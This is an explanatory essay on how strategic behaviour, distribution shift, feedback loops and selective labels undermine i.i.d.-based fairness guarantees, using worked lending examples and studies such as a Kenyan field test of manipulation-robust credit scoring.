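# How strategic behaviour, distribution shift and feedback loops break the i.i.d. assumption in algorithmic fairness

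## What fairness guarantees assume about data

Algorithmic fairness studies whether automated decisions treat different groups of people equitably, and how to build systems whose decisions do. Its standard cases are lending, hiring, bail and policing, where an institution fits a statistical model to past cases and uses it to decide new ones. Researchers have proposed dozens of formal fairness criteria and methods for training models to meet them. Most of these methods assume that past and future cases are independent draws from one fixed population, or "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). This assumption fails when people adapt to the decision rule, when economic conditions change, when decisions alter later outcomes, and when outcomes are observed for only some applicants.

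### A lender and four criteria

Suppose a lender is choosing among applicants from two groups, A and B. It knows features of each applicant, such as income, existing debt and repayment history. The label is the outcome the lender wants to predict, which is whether the applicant would repay. A decision rule (often called a policy or a classifier) is the function that turns features into acceptance or rejection. The lender tests a rule on held-out data, the records of 1,300 past applicants that it set aside while building the rule.

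| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, accepted | 320 | 20 | 340 |
| Group A, rejected | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Group B, accepted | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Group B, rejected | 80 | 320 | 400 |

A real lender couldn't fill in the rows for rejected applicants, because someone who never receives a loan can't repay it or default on it. For now, we treat the numbers as known.

Each of the usual group criteria requires some rate to be equal in groups A and B. Demographic parity compares acceptance rates. The lender's rule fails this criterion because it accepts 68% of group A (340 of 500) and 50% of group B (400 of 800). Equal opportunity, introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), compares acceptance rates only among people who would repay. The rule passes because it accepts 320 of the 400 such people in each group, a true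 positive rate of 80%. Equalized odds, from the same paper, also requires equal false positive rates, meaning the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan. The rule passes again because that share is 20% in both groups. Predictive parity compares the share of accepted applicants who repay. The rule fails because that share is 94% in A and 80% in B.

With D = 1 for acceptance, Y = 1 for repayment and G for the group, the definitions are:

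- demographic parity: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)
- equal opportunity: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)
- equalized odds: the equal opportunity condition, and the same equation with Y = 0
- predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The verdict is mixed because the two groups have different base rates. The base rate is the share of a group that would repay, which is 80% in A and 50% in B. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that an imperfect rule cannot have both predictive parity and equal error rates when base rates differ.

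Each of these definitions is a statement about probabilities, which are defined over a population. Hardt and colleagues explicitly assume a single source distribution over features, labels and group membership, and they set sampling error aside by treating that distribution as known. Whether a rule is fair in this sense therefore depends on the population as well as the rule. The same rule, with the same thresholds, can satisfy equal opportunity among last year's applicants and violate it among next year's.

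### What i.i.d. means and what it buys

"Identically distributed" means every case comes from the same joint distribution. For example, an applicant in March is as likely to be a high-income repayer from group B as an applicant in December. "Independent" means that once the distribution is known, knowing one case doesn't help predict another. The two conditions can fail separately. If half the applicants work at one factory, each may have the same chance of default as before, but their defaults are not independent because they default together when the factory closes.

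*On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a bank to distinguish the two parts of the i.i.d. assumption. Labels are not identically distributed over time because the economy and recent events affect them. They are not independent either, because a loan granted today can change whether the borrower, or people around the borrower, will be able to repay a later one.

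If the 400 repaying applicants in group A are i.i.d., the number the lender accepts behaves like the number of heads in 400 tosses of a coin with unknown probability p of heads. The standard error of the measured true positive rate is √(p(1−p)/400), which is at most 0.025, so 95 times in 100 the measured rate lies within 1.96 × 0.025, or about five percentage points, of the true rate. At a rate of 80%, the margin is about four points. The difference between two groups' rates is noisier than either rate alone, so if both groups have a measured rate of 80%, the true gap could still be about five points.

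*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a general guarantee for equalized odds. The guarantee covers the larger of two gaps between the groups, the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. Given enough i.i.d. cases, the measured value of that larger gap differs from its population value by at most 2√(ln(16/δ)/m) with probability at least 1 − δ, where m is the expected number of cases in the smallest combination of group and label. In the lender's table, that combination is the 100 would-be defaulters in group A, and the bound at 95% confidence is 48 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. The constants are loose, but the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so more records from group B don't improve a comparison limited by the few defaulters in group A.

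Woodworth and colleagues also explain why nobody can certify exact fairness from a sample. If one group has two applicants who would repay and the other has three, the possible true positive rates are 0, 1/2 and 1 for the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for the second. The rates can be equal only if the lender accepts all five of these applicants or none of them. Even when the rates are equal in a large sample, they almost certainly differ somewhat in the population. Woodworth and colleagues therefore require only approximate fairness, in which the gap between groups is at most some chosen α.

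Real audits often have far fewer than 400 cases. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of how reproducible fairness audits are, includes a comparison of true positive rates by race in diabetes data based on 43 and 31 hospital readmissions. At those sizes, the five-point margin becomes roughly 15 and 18 points. Even these margins are too narrow, because the readmissions come from only 38 and 24 patients, and two stays by one patient are hardly independent. Bootstrap intervals, which analysts compute by resampling the data many times, do not solve the problem. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that they become unreliable when samples are extremely small.

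The i.i.d. assumption also makes it easy to choose among fair rules without losing fairness. Suppose the lender has several rules that each satisfy equalized odds, and wants to do as well as the best of them. With i.i.d. data, the lender can follow the rule that did best on past cases, and its decisions will still satisfy equalized odds. Blum and colleagues considered sequences in which the label distribution changes once, halfway through, with groups of equal size and equal numbers of positive and negative labels overall. They proved that any method that ignores group membership must, in some such cases, either do worse than the best rule or violate equalized odds. Methods that use group membership have the same limitation, although the proof for them needs less evenly balanced groups.

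### From the test to the loan office

Suppose the lender's rule passes its test and goes into use. The reasoning that connects the two events usually stays implicit. Written out, it runs:

1. The rule met the fairness criterion on held-out data, up to sampling error.
2. People's features do not respond to the rule.
3. The population, and the link from features to label, stay as they were.
4. Decisions do not alter later labels.
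5. The labelled cases represent everyone who will apply.
6. Therefore the rule meets the criterion in use.

The argument is almost valid. Read strictly, the third premise, that the population stays as it was, already excludes people changing their features, but it is more useful to reserve it for changes with outside causes, such as a recession. The lender has measured only what it needs to support the first premise. The other premises are about how applicants, markets and the lender's own records behave, and the held-out test provides no evidence about them. Analysts typically make held-out data by shuffling one historical file and splitting it, so the two parts resemble each other no matter what has happened in the world since.

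The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) calls the step from past patterns to future individuals a "leap of faith". Human populations change, sometimes rapidly, whereas a probability distribution is "immutable" and stays the same however many samples are drawn from it. The book adds that the standard set-up gives each pairing of features and outcome a fixed probability, so by definition the prediction cannot influence the outcome. The set-up therefore doesn't apply when a school predicts that a student will drop out and then helps the student to stay.

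| Premise | What denies it | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| The rule met the criterion on held-out data | Sampling error | The test contains too few repaying applicants from B |
| Features do not respond to the rule | Strategic behaviour | Applicants pay down a credit card just before applying |
| Population and link to the label stay put | Economic and population shifts | In a recession the same score means a higher risk |
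| Decisions do not alter later labels | Effects on people's prospects | A default makes the borrower's next loan harder to repay |
| Labelled cases represent everyone | Selective labels | Repayment records exist only for accepted applicants |

A fairness guarantee's conclusion can still hold when its assumption about the data fails. For example, a recession might affect repaying applicants in groups A and B equally and leave the true positive rates equal. But the guarantee no longer gives the lender a reason to believe that they are equal.

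In March 2018, about fifty experts from universities, industry and government met in Philadelphia to take stock of fairness research. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) summarised the meeting in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*. They wrote that the vast majority of computer science work on fairness had focused on "one-shot classification tasks", in which a model decides a batch of cases once and the analysis ends there. But real systems operate in environments that change, "sometimes because of the actions of the learning algorithm itself".

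Chouldechova and Roth say elsewhere in their report that group criteria are attractive partly because they can be achieved without any assumptions about the data. That is true of the shape of the distribution, which can be anything, but achieving the criteria on future data still requires assuming that the distribution stays the same.

The diagnosis still largely holds. Chouldechova and Roth (2020), in the journal version of *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, still described current work as mostly "supervised learning in static settings". Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the alternatives in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* and found a substantial literature on fairness over time, but most approaches still assumed a constant environment. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) report in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*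 that researchers still commonly weigh accuracy against fairness on historical, static data. This is because the alternatives require either knowledge of how decisions affect people, which is hard to obtain, or experiments on them, and few would defend randomizing bail decisions.

### Changes the lender causes and changes it does not

The literature calls a change exogenous if its source lies outside the deployed model and endogenous if deploying the model causes it. For a lender adopting a new rule, a recession is exogenous because it would happen anyway, while applicants paying down a card to clear the rule's threshold is an endogenous change. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) gives a pandemic and a financial crisis as exogenous cases. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives medical examples of both kinds. The population ages regardless of any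 software, but a system for triaging patients may alter which patients arrive.

A change in the data that the model did not cause can be enough to undo a fairness result. In a 2023 experiment, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* tested a model that predicts whether a chest X-ray is free of abnormalities. On images from the collection that supplied its training data, the false positive rates for men and women differed by a statistically insignificant 0.1 percentage points. On a second collection, which differed for reasons unrelated to the model, the gap was 3.2 points, and women were underdiagnosed more often.

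When a population changes for outside reasons, a lender can compare candidate rules by testing them all on fresh records, because every rule would face the same new population. This does not work when the rule itself causes the change, because each candidate would produce a different population, and a shared test set would describe one that none of them would face for long.

Valdrighi and colleagues model a lender choosing from a set of rules, each optimal on the original data for some weighting of the lender's losses against fairness. Applicants later return with credit scores that earlier decisions have raised or lowered. In simulations based on FICO scores, the standard American credit scores, each rule was evaluated on the population it had produced. For rules that put little weight on fairness, some fairer rule in the set did at least as well on both losses and fairness and better on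 one. This result comes from a version of the model in which rejecting an applicant costs the lender nothing, and it depends on how far repayment raises a score compared with how far default lowers it. No test on the original data could have revealed it. Performative prediction is the general framework for such cases, in which deploying a model changes the distribution it faces.

It can be hard to tell from the data which kind of change has occurred. If card balances fall across group B, applicants may be trying to satisfy the lender's rule, or they may have received a tax rebate. Selective labels don't fit neatly into either category, because the lender's decisions make the data incomplete even if the population doesn't change.

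### Why more data of the same kind does not help

The natural reaction of a statistician to a shaky estimate is to collect more cases. For the lender, the error that matters has two parts:

gap in use − measured gap = (gap in use − gap in the old population) + (gap in the old population − measured gap)

Sample size affects only the bracket on the right. Suppose a downturn cuts the incomes of many people in group B who would still repay, and their scores drop below the threshold. The true positive rate in B falls from 80% to 65%, while in A it stays at 80%. A test on 400 repaying applicants from before the downturn puts the rate for group B at 80%, plus or minus about four points. A test on 40,000 narrows the margin to 0.4 points, but its estimate is still 15 points higher than the rate after the downturn.

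More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem for the other mechanisms either. However many records the lender has from before it announced its rule, none of them include people responding to it. Ten more years of loans made under an old policy still describe only the borrowers that policy produced. More repayment histories from accepted applicants add no information about rejected applicants, unless the lender assumes the two groups are alike. In each case, the lender needs different records, either from after the rule took effect or from people it would ordinarily have refused.

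### What the lender can check with less

The four criteria require different data. Equal opportunity and equalized odds require the labels of rejected applicants, which the lender never sees. Predictive parity requires labels only for accepted applicants, which the lender learns as borrowers repay or default. Demographic parity requires no labels, only the lender's decisions and each applicant's group membership, so the lender can compute each group's acceptance rate the same day it makes its decisions.

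Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, make the point precisely using sequences of coin tosses whose bias may change at every step. A monitor that reports the share of heads so far needs to store only a running average and the number of tosses, and its report is always correct, with no assumption about how the coins behave. If heads represent acceptances and the monitor keeps a separate average for each group, the lender has an exact measure of demographic parity to date.

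However, it provides no forecast. Cano and colleagues show that without assumptions, no monitor can estimate the long-run share. Their counterexample is a coin that lands tails on every toss up to some unknown point and heads on every toss after it. An observer who has seen only tails, however many, cannot tell whether the switch is still to come.

A running average also changes slowly, because the t-th decision can move it by at most 1/t. If the lender accepts 60% of the first 9,000 applicants from group B and 30% of the next 1,000, the average is still 57%. An average over only recent months would show the drop, but it would include fewer decisions and so vary more with who happened to apply.

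Demographic parity is the easiest fairness criterion to monitor, but it is also among the easiest to satisfy badly. Hardt and colleagues object that it permits a lender to accept qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. This can happen without ill will when the lender has little training data on one group and so chooses poorly within it. The acceptance rates would continue to match, and the problem would first show up in defaults.

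## People who change their features to be accepted

Applicants who know what a lender measures have a reason to change it. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) observe in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that even creditworthy people in the United States open new credit lines on a schedule meant to raise their scores. This breaks the lender's assumption that applicants' features do not respond to its rule.

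Strategic classification models this response as a game with two moves. The institution publishes a decision rule. Each person then sees the rule and changes their features, at a cost, if acceptance is worth the effort. The standard version comes from *Strategic Classification* (2016), by three colleagues and Moritz Hardt, who also helped to introduce equal opportunity. If f(x) is 1 when the rule accepts features x and 0 when it rejects them, a person who starts at x moves to the features x′ that maximise

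f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c is the cost of the move, in units of what acceptance is worth. A person therefore never spends more than 1, and someone the rule already accepts stays put. Economists call this a Stackelberg game: the first player commits to a move knowing how the second will reply. The institution can work out the replies in advance and raise its bar to allow for them.

In this version of the game, people change their features but not their label. A borrower who pays down a credit card the day before applying for a loan raises their credit score without changing their chance of repaying. This is gaming, as opposed to improvement, where the effort also makes the borrower more likely to repay.

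If gaming is equally hard for everyone, it need not reduce accuracy. Suppose the true standard is a score of 60 and every applicant can add up to 20 points. A bar of 80 accepts exactly those who started at 60 or above. Hardt and his co-authors proved that, for a certain class of cost functions, an institution that anticipates gaming can come arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) studied what happens when gaming is easier for one group than another.

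### One standard and two groups

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants, with initial scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Those who start at 60 or above would repay and the rest would default, so 400 applicants in each group are qualified. Members of group A can add up to 20 points before the loan stops being worth the effort, while members of group B can add only 10.

If nobody gamed, the lender could set the bar at 60, make no mistakes and meet all four fairness criteria. With gaming, the results depend on where the lender sets the bar.

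| Published bar | Lowest starting score accepted in A | Lowest starting score accepted in B | Errors in A | Errors in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 200 unqualified accepted | 100 unqualified accepted |
| 70 | 50 | 60 | 100 unqualified accepted | none |
| 75 | 55 | 65 | 50 unqualified accepted | 50 qualified rejected |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | none | 100 qualified rejected |

The two groups have identical scores and base rates, but the criteria now conflict over which bar is fair. Equal opportunity holds at 60 and 70, where every qualified applicant gets a loan, and fails at 80, where the true positive rate is 100% in A and 75% in B. Predictive parity fails at the three lower bars and holds at 80, because everyone who clears that bar would repay. Demographic parity fails by ten percentage points at all four bars, since A can reach each one from ten points further down. Unequal costs are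 enough to produce this conflict, whereas Chouldechova's required unequal base rates.

Any bar from 70 to 80 produces 100 errors, so a lender that only counts errors has no reason to prefer one bar over another, but most lenders would have a reason. If a default costs more than a lost customer, or if more of the applicants come from A, the best bar is 80. At that bar, every error is the rejection of a qualified member of B.

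A bar of 80 for group A and 70 for group B would sort both groups perfectly. Hu and colleagues exclude this option because institutions can seldom set different standards for different groups, especially where group membership is a legally protected characteristic. Much of what follows depends on that restriction.

### Why the errors favour the group that games cheaply

The pattern in the example is general. Each group has one bar that sorts it perfectly, which is the highest score that a person exactly at the true standard would be willing to move to. If τ is the group's true standard and c(x) its cost function, with a move from x to y costing c(y) − c(x), that bar σ solves c(σ) − c(τ) = 1. Hu and colleagues assume that no increase in score costs A more than B, and that the true standard for B is no higher than the standard for A, so B's perfect bar is never above A's. A bar outside the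 range between these two is worse than one of them, however the lender weighs wrong acceptances against wrong rejections. Inside the range, the only possible errors are accepting unqualified members of A and rejecting qualified members of B.

The result extends to rules with many features, provided the cost of changing them is linear. Each applicant then changes only the feature that raises their score most per unit of cost. The lender can design a rule that anticipates this for one group, but again no single rule can do so for both.

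Who is misclassified depends on the assumption about the standards. If members of B needed a starting score of 75 to be good risks, B's perfect bar would be 85, above A's 80, and a bar between them would reject qualified members of A and accept unqualified members of B. Hu and colleagues defend their ordering with the SAT, the American college admissions test, where scores are skewed by race even before anyone pays for coaching, so the same score can indicate more ability in the disadvantaged group. That is plausible for test scores, but a lender would have to check it for credit data.

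The lender's choice of bar within the range depends on how the cost of each further point changes. Hu and colleagues show this for equally large groups with evenly spread scores, where A's costs are a fixed fraction of B's and the two errors carry equal penalties. If each further point is harder to gain than the last, the lender picks the strict bar and wrongly rejects members of B. If each further point is easier, it picks the lenient bar and wrongly accepts members of A. When every point costs the same, as in the example above, all the bars in the range are equally good.

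"Cost" in these models includes money, time, information and access to people who know how the system works. A $200 course is also a larger sacrifice for a poorer family than for a richer one. Hu and colleagues show that this difference is mathematically equivalent to a difference in costs, so the cost condition can hold even where prices are identical.

### A subsidy that leaves both groups worse off

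Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy meant to help B reach the bar, such as a university paying for test preparation, can leave some applicants in both groups worse off and none better off. In their model, the institution pays the same share of the costs of everyone in B. It chooses that share and the bar together to minimise its errors plus a weighted charge for the subsidy.

In the main example, applicants belong to two equally large groups, A and B, and their features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true threshold for being qualified is 0.4 in A and 0.3 in B. The cost functions for changing features are 8√x + x for A and 12√x for B. Without a subsidy, the institution sets its threshold at about 0.398, which classifies everyone in B correctly but wrongly accepts members of A whose features started between 0.272 and 0.4.

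With the subsidy, the institution pays 44% of B's costs and raises the bar to about 0.546. It now classifies A perfectly but wrongly rejects members of B who started between 0.3 and 0.348. Members of B who still get in spend more than before. Someone who starts at 0.35 used to spend 0.47 of the value of acceptance to reach the bar and now spends 0.99, net of the subsidy. Members of A are also worse off, because some lose an acceptance they did not merit and the others must change their features more, without a subsidy.

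The institution gains because the subsidy narrows the difference between what the two groups can reach. Without it, a bar of 0.546 would have excluded members of B with starting values up to 0.43. The subsidy makes this stricter bar acceptable to the institution, but the bar harms B more than the subsidy helps.

The theorem only establishes that such cases exist, so how often they would occur outside the model is unknown. Hu and colleagues find the same loss for both groups even with simple linear costs, and even when the institution counts a wrongful rejection as twice as bad as a wrongful acceptance. An institution that wants to help can avoid this loss by paying the subsidy without changing how it classifies people. Hu and colleagues also describe cases in which the institution and both groups would all prefer that nobody could manipulate their features.

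### What qualified people pay

Error rates leave out part of the harm. At a bar of 80, the lender in the example treats every member of A correctly, but A's qualified applicants between 60 and 80 must all spend effort to get the loan they would have received at a bar of 60 in a world without gaming. Milli and colleagues define the social burden of a rule to capture this cost:

social burden = E[ lowest cost of reaching features the rule accepts | Y = 1 ]

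Social burden is the average, over people with the positive label, of the least they would have to spend to be accepted. It includes people who would decide the effort was not worth it. For example, a qualified member of B who starts at 62 and needs 80 to be accepted is counted at a cost of 1.8 times the value of the loan, although nobody would pay that much.

In the example, the burden at a bar of 60 is zero in both groups. At 70 it is 6.3% of the loan's value in A and 12.5% in B. At 80 it is 25% in A and 50% in B, so the lender's protection against gaming has created a gap of 25 percentage points between the groups.

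Milli and colleagues prove that the conflict between accuracy and burden is unavoidable under their assumptions. They assume that each person has some likelihood of having the positive label, and that moving to features with a higher likelihood takes more effort, while moving to features with a lower one takes none. Any rule is then equivalent to a threshold on that likelihood, because people who game move to the accepted point that takes the least effort. Without gaming, the most accurate threshold is 0.5, but with gaming, accuracy rises as the threshold increases from 0.5 to some higher value, then falls. The burden never falls as the threshold rises, so any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the 0.5 threshold must impose a larger burden.

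The assumption about costs is strong because it puts all the ways of gaming on a single scale. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, allow for a student who can raise a test score but cannot change last year's grades. The two models still lead to similar conclusions about groups. Milli and colleagues find that the burden can fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group, and that the gap between groups widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

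*Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) uses about 116,000 FICO credit scores of White people and 16,000 of Black people. Whatever score one picks, a larger share of Black people fall below it, which Keswani and Celis call feature bias. Black applicants therefore need more points on average to reach any single threshold, and if each point costs both groups the same, their expected cost is higher. The direction of this gap is well supported, though its size is not, because the records contain scores and defaults but not the cost of raising a score. In their main analysis, Keswani and Celis assume that the cost equals the number of points gained.

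Milli and colleagues recommend a threshold between the one that ignores gaming and the one that maximises accuracy, and argue that earlier research had considered only those two extremes. Their theorem does not determine where between them the threshold should fall. That depends on how much a wrongly granted loan matters compared with the effort of honest borrowers, which is a value judgement that cannot be derived from the data.

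### Fairness constraints when people can respond

Training the lender's rule under a fairness constraint may not solve these problems. Keswani and Celis cite a finding by Estornell and colleagues that rules constrained to satisfy demographic parity or equalized odds can become less fair, by those same measures, than unconstrained rules once people have gamed the rules.

This can happen even when everyone finds it equally hard to change their features. In a small example, each group has 100 applicants, and every applicant can add 10 points.

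| Starting score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 20 | 20 |
| 60 to 69 | 20 | 5 |
| 50 to 59 | 10 | 20 |
| Below 50 | 50 | 55 |

On the original scores, a bar of 60 accepts 40 people from A and 25 from B. A bar of 70 accepts 20 from each, so a lender that wants demographic parity chooses 70. But then the applicants who scored in the 60s raise their scores to 70, and the lender accepts 40 from A and 25 from B. If it had kept the bar at 60, those in the 50s would have raised their scores to 60, and it would have accepted 50 from A and 45 from B. The bar of 70 satisfied the constraint on the old data only because many members of A were just below it, where they were best placed to respond.

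Keswani and Celis consider a different failure, in which a rule accepts equal shares of both groups but the rejected members of one need much more effort to be accepted. When effort is proportional to the number of points an applicant needs to gain and acceptance rates are equal, the gap in average effort is the share of applicants rejected multiplied by the difference between the two groups' average shortfalls among rejected members. If the lender rejects half of each group, and the rejected members of A are 10 points short on average while those of B are 25 points short, the gap is 7.5 points per applicant. Demographic parity does not limit these shortfalls. In simulations with 500 people per group, Keswani and Celis increased the spread of scores, keeping the disadvantaged group's spread twice the other's. The gap in effort grew, although the rule still met its limit on the difference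 in acceptance rates.

To remedy this, they constrain the cost gap. They derive upper and lower bounds on it from limits on how steeply costs rise and from quantities that a lender can compute, such as the share of each group it rejects and the average score of those people. The lender then minimises its errors while keeping the upper bound small. On the FICO data and on a standard dataset of American incomes, this lowered the costs for the minority group.

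The method requires a lender to know the costs and to be allowed to use different thresholds for different groups, and a lender may lack either. Separate thresholds are needed because, under feature bias, any threshold shared by all groups leaves the disadvantaged group with the higher cost. Hu and colleagues assumed that institutions are not allowed to use them. The disagreement is as much about law and policy as about mathematics, and the remedy is much less effective where the law forbids separate thresholds.

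Another solution is to randomise some decisions. In the first example, suppose the lender rejects everyone below 50, accepts everyone at 70 or above, and in between raises the chance of acceptance by five percentage points for each point of score. For a member of A, the effort of gaining an extra point then exactly offsets the benefit of the extra chance. For a member of B, the effort is twice the benefit, so nobody gains by gaming. On average the lender makes 50 errors in each group, 25 of each kind. That is the same total as with the best fixed bars, but the errors are split equally between the groups, all four criteria hold on average, and nobody wastes effort on gaming.

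Such a rule also comes closer to individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Under a fixed bar of 80, a member of B who starts at 69 has no chance and one who starts at 71 can be certain of a loan. Under the lottery their chances are 95% and 100%.

The calculation assumes that costs rise linearly and that applicants are indifferent to risk. If gaming were easier, the lender would have to spread the lottery over a wider range of scores and accept more errors. Two people with the same score may also get different answers, which a rejected applicant might reasonably resent. Braverman and Garg, whose work Keswani and Celis also describe, proposed a related approach in which the institution adds noise to the features to address differences in acceptance rates between groups. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*,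 object that randomising a rule defeats a main purpose of publishing it, which is to let people know how an institution evaluates them.

### The Kenya experiment

The results so far come from theory or from data on people who were not responding to the rule under study. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report what they believe is the first field test of a rule designed to withstand gaming. The test involved 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, with challenges running in 2019 and 2020.

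Many Kenyans borrow through apps that score them on how they use their phones. At the time of the study, 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding. Applicants had already begun to manipulate their scores. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use and paid people according to what it predicted about them.

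Each week the app gave every participant a challenge. In control weeks they received a fixed sum and had no reason to change their behaviour. In other weeks the app paid them for one behaviour chosen at random, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This random assignment let the researchers measure how much each payment changed each behaviour. They assumed that changing a behaviour by Δ units has a cost of ½kΔ², where k is specific to the behaviour, so a payment of b per unit shifts it by b/k. The measured responses were roughly linear, as this model predicts, although people reacted less to penalties than to rewards.

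By these estimates, paying one cent per action would produce about 29 extra outgoing texts a week but two extra outgoing calls. Incoming messages and calls were harder to change than outgoing ones. Complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. People who rated their technical skills highly found gaming 9% easier on average, and people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

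In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Calling more often does not raise anyone's income, so doing it to win the money was gaming in the strict sense. The researchers compared two kinds of linear rule. The standard kind, LASSO, is a regression that drops weak predictors and assumes that behaviour will not change. The other, which they call strategy-robust, has weights chosen to predict well after people respond to the rule. For income, the robust rule dropped incoming texts, cut the weight on outgoing texts by nearly three quarters and kept most of the weight on outgoing calls. The researchers also varied whether participants saw the formula.

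| Typical prediction error, in dollars | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rule | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. If a lender switched to a robust rule when it disclosed, its error would be only 9.3% higher than under the hidden standard rule. Björkegren and colleagues had put this second figure at about 8% in the 2020 version. The revised estimate has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so it is compatible with an increase of about 1% to 18%. The robust rule's advantage under disclosure was statistically significant across all the predicted characteristics together (p = 0.021), but not for income alone (p = 0.495).

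Gaming damages a prediction when people differ in their ability to game and those differences cannot be observed. If everyone had the same ability, according to the 2020 version, everyone's behaviour would shift by the same amount, and a rule could correct for it. Gaming can even improve a prediction if people with the desired characteristic find it easier, because their effort then signals that they have it. In the lending example, ease of gaming depended on group membership and not on whether the person would repay, so the effort did not signal repayment.

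Several features of the experiment limit what a lender can infer from it. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, and the rules used at most three behaviours so that people could understand them on a small screen. The stakes were a few dollars for a week, similar to a typical digital loan in Kenya but far below a mortgage. Some people gamed the rules twice as easily as others, which supports the premise of unequal costs, but the experiment did not test whether this difference follows ethnicity, sex or wealth. It also compared the rules on overall accuracy and did not test whether a robust rule makes errors more equal between groups.

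### Whether people know the rule

The game assumes that applicants know the rule and respond to it in the best possible way, but few real applicants do. Milli and colleagues concede that people are unlikely to respond this way in practice, and the Kenyan results support this for hidden rules. When participants knew only which characteristic the app was trying to guess, Björkegren and colleagues found that 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction. People trying to look like high earners appeared to make fewer calls and send more texts, while the rule rewarded the opposite. When participants knew the formula, 75% of the changes went in the right direction, although only 17% were both right and statistically significant.

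Participants had considerable help in making even that response. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the app explained the formula in ordinary language and had sliders for trying out different amounts of calling and texting. The researchers rounded the weights to whole numbers because people in focus groups had struggled with decimals. A bank's letter explaining a refusal provides no comparable help.

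So the objection carries weight in the short run for a lender whose rule is secret, but it is less convincing over longer periods. The Kenyan fraudster took several months to learn an unpublished rule. In Colombia, after local officials learned how a formula determined eligibility for a welfare programme, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget, according to a 2011 study cited by Björkegren and colleagues. Secrecy also conflicts with laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

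Partial knowledge of a scoring rule may be worse for fairness than full knowledge. Suppose that in the lending example only members of A learn how the score works. They can still add 20 points, while B's members, who could have added 10, add none. The bar that sorts B perfectly drops to 60 and the bar that sorts A perfectly stays at 80, so the range in which reducing errors in one group increases them in the other doubles in width. At a bar of 80, the lender would now reject 200 of B's 400 qualified applicants instead of 100. Publishing the rule and helping those least able to use it could narrow this gap, but would also invite more gaming overall.

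A lender can also expect gaming that doesn't happen. If it sets a bar of 80 and nobody in either group responds, it turns away half of the qualified applicants in each. Equal opportunity still holds, but 400 people who would have repaid go without a loan. In Kenya, the robust rules had errors only about 2% higher than the standard ones on behaviour from the control weeks. But Björkegren and colleagues found that a version of their model that assumed too much variation in gaming predicted performance worse than one that assumed no response.

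The lender therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how hard gaming is. Few lenders could run an experiment like the Kenyan one, but surveying people is cheaper. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and staff of the centre that ran the study, how Kenyans would respond to each incentive. Respondents generally underestimated how hard gaming was, and their guesses had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured difficulty. In simulations where the rules were disclosed, rules built on these guesses still predicted income substantially better than the standard rule did, and predicted intelligence about as well.

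## When effort changes the outcome and not only the appearance

In the lending example with two identical groups of 1,000 applicants, members of A could add 20 points to their scores and members of B could add 10, but only those who started at 60 or above would repay. Suppose instead that applicants raise their scores by paying off debts or finding steadier work, so that someone who starts at 50 and reaches 60 will repay like someone who started at 60.

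When the added points didn't reflect a better ability to repay, a bar of 60 let in 300 unqualified applicants. Now that they do, the same bar produces no errors. Everyone in A who starts at 40 or above and everyone in B who starts at 50 or above reaches it, and all 1,100 repay. A bar of 80, which protected the lender from gaming, now does worse. Members of A who start between 40 and 60 can't reach it, so they don't try. The lender ends up with 700 good borrowers and still rejects 100 qualified members of B.

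At the bar of 60, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity all hold, because the rule makes no mistakes. Demographic parity fails because the acceptance rates are 60% and 50%. The base rates, which both started at 40%, are now also 60% and 50%. They depend on the lender's rule, although fairness criteria usually treat them as fixed.

### Telling improvement from gaming

Many real actions are hard to classify as gaming or improvement. A course for a university entrance test may teach pupils to eliminate wrong answers, which raises only the score, and also algebra, which they will need later. Someone who opens a credit line to raise their credit score also gains spare credit, which might help them get through a month without wages or lead them into debts they can't repay. Opening the credit line counts as improvement only if it makes them more likely to repay.

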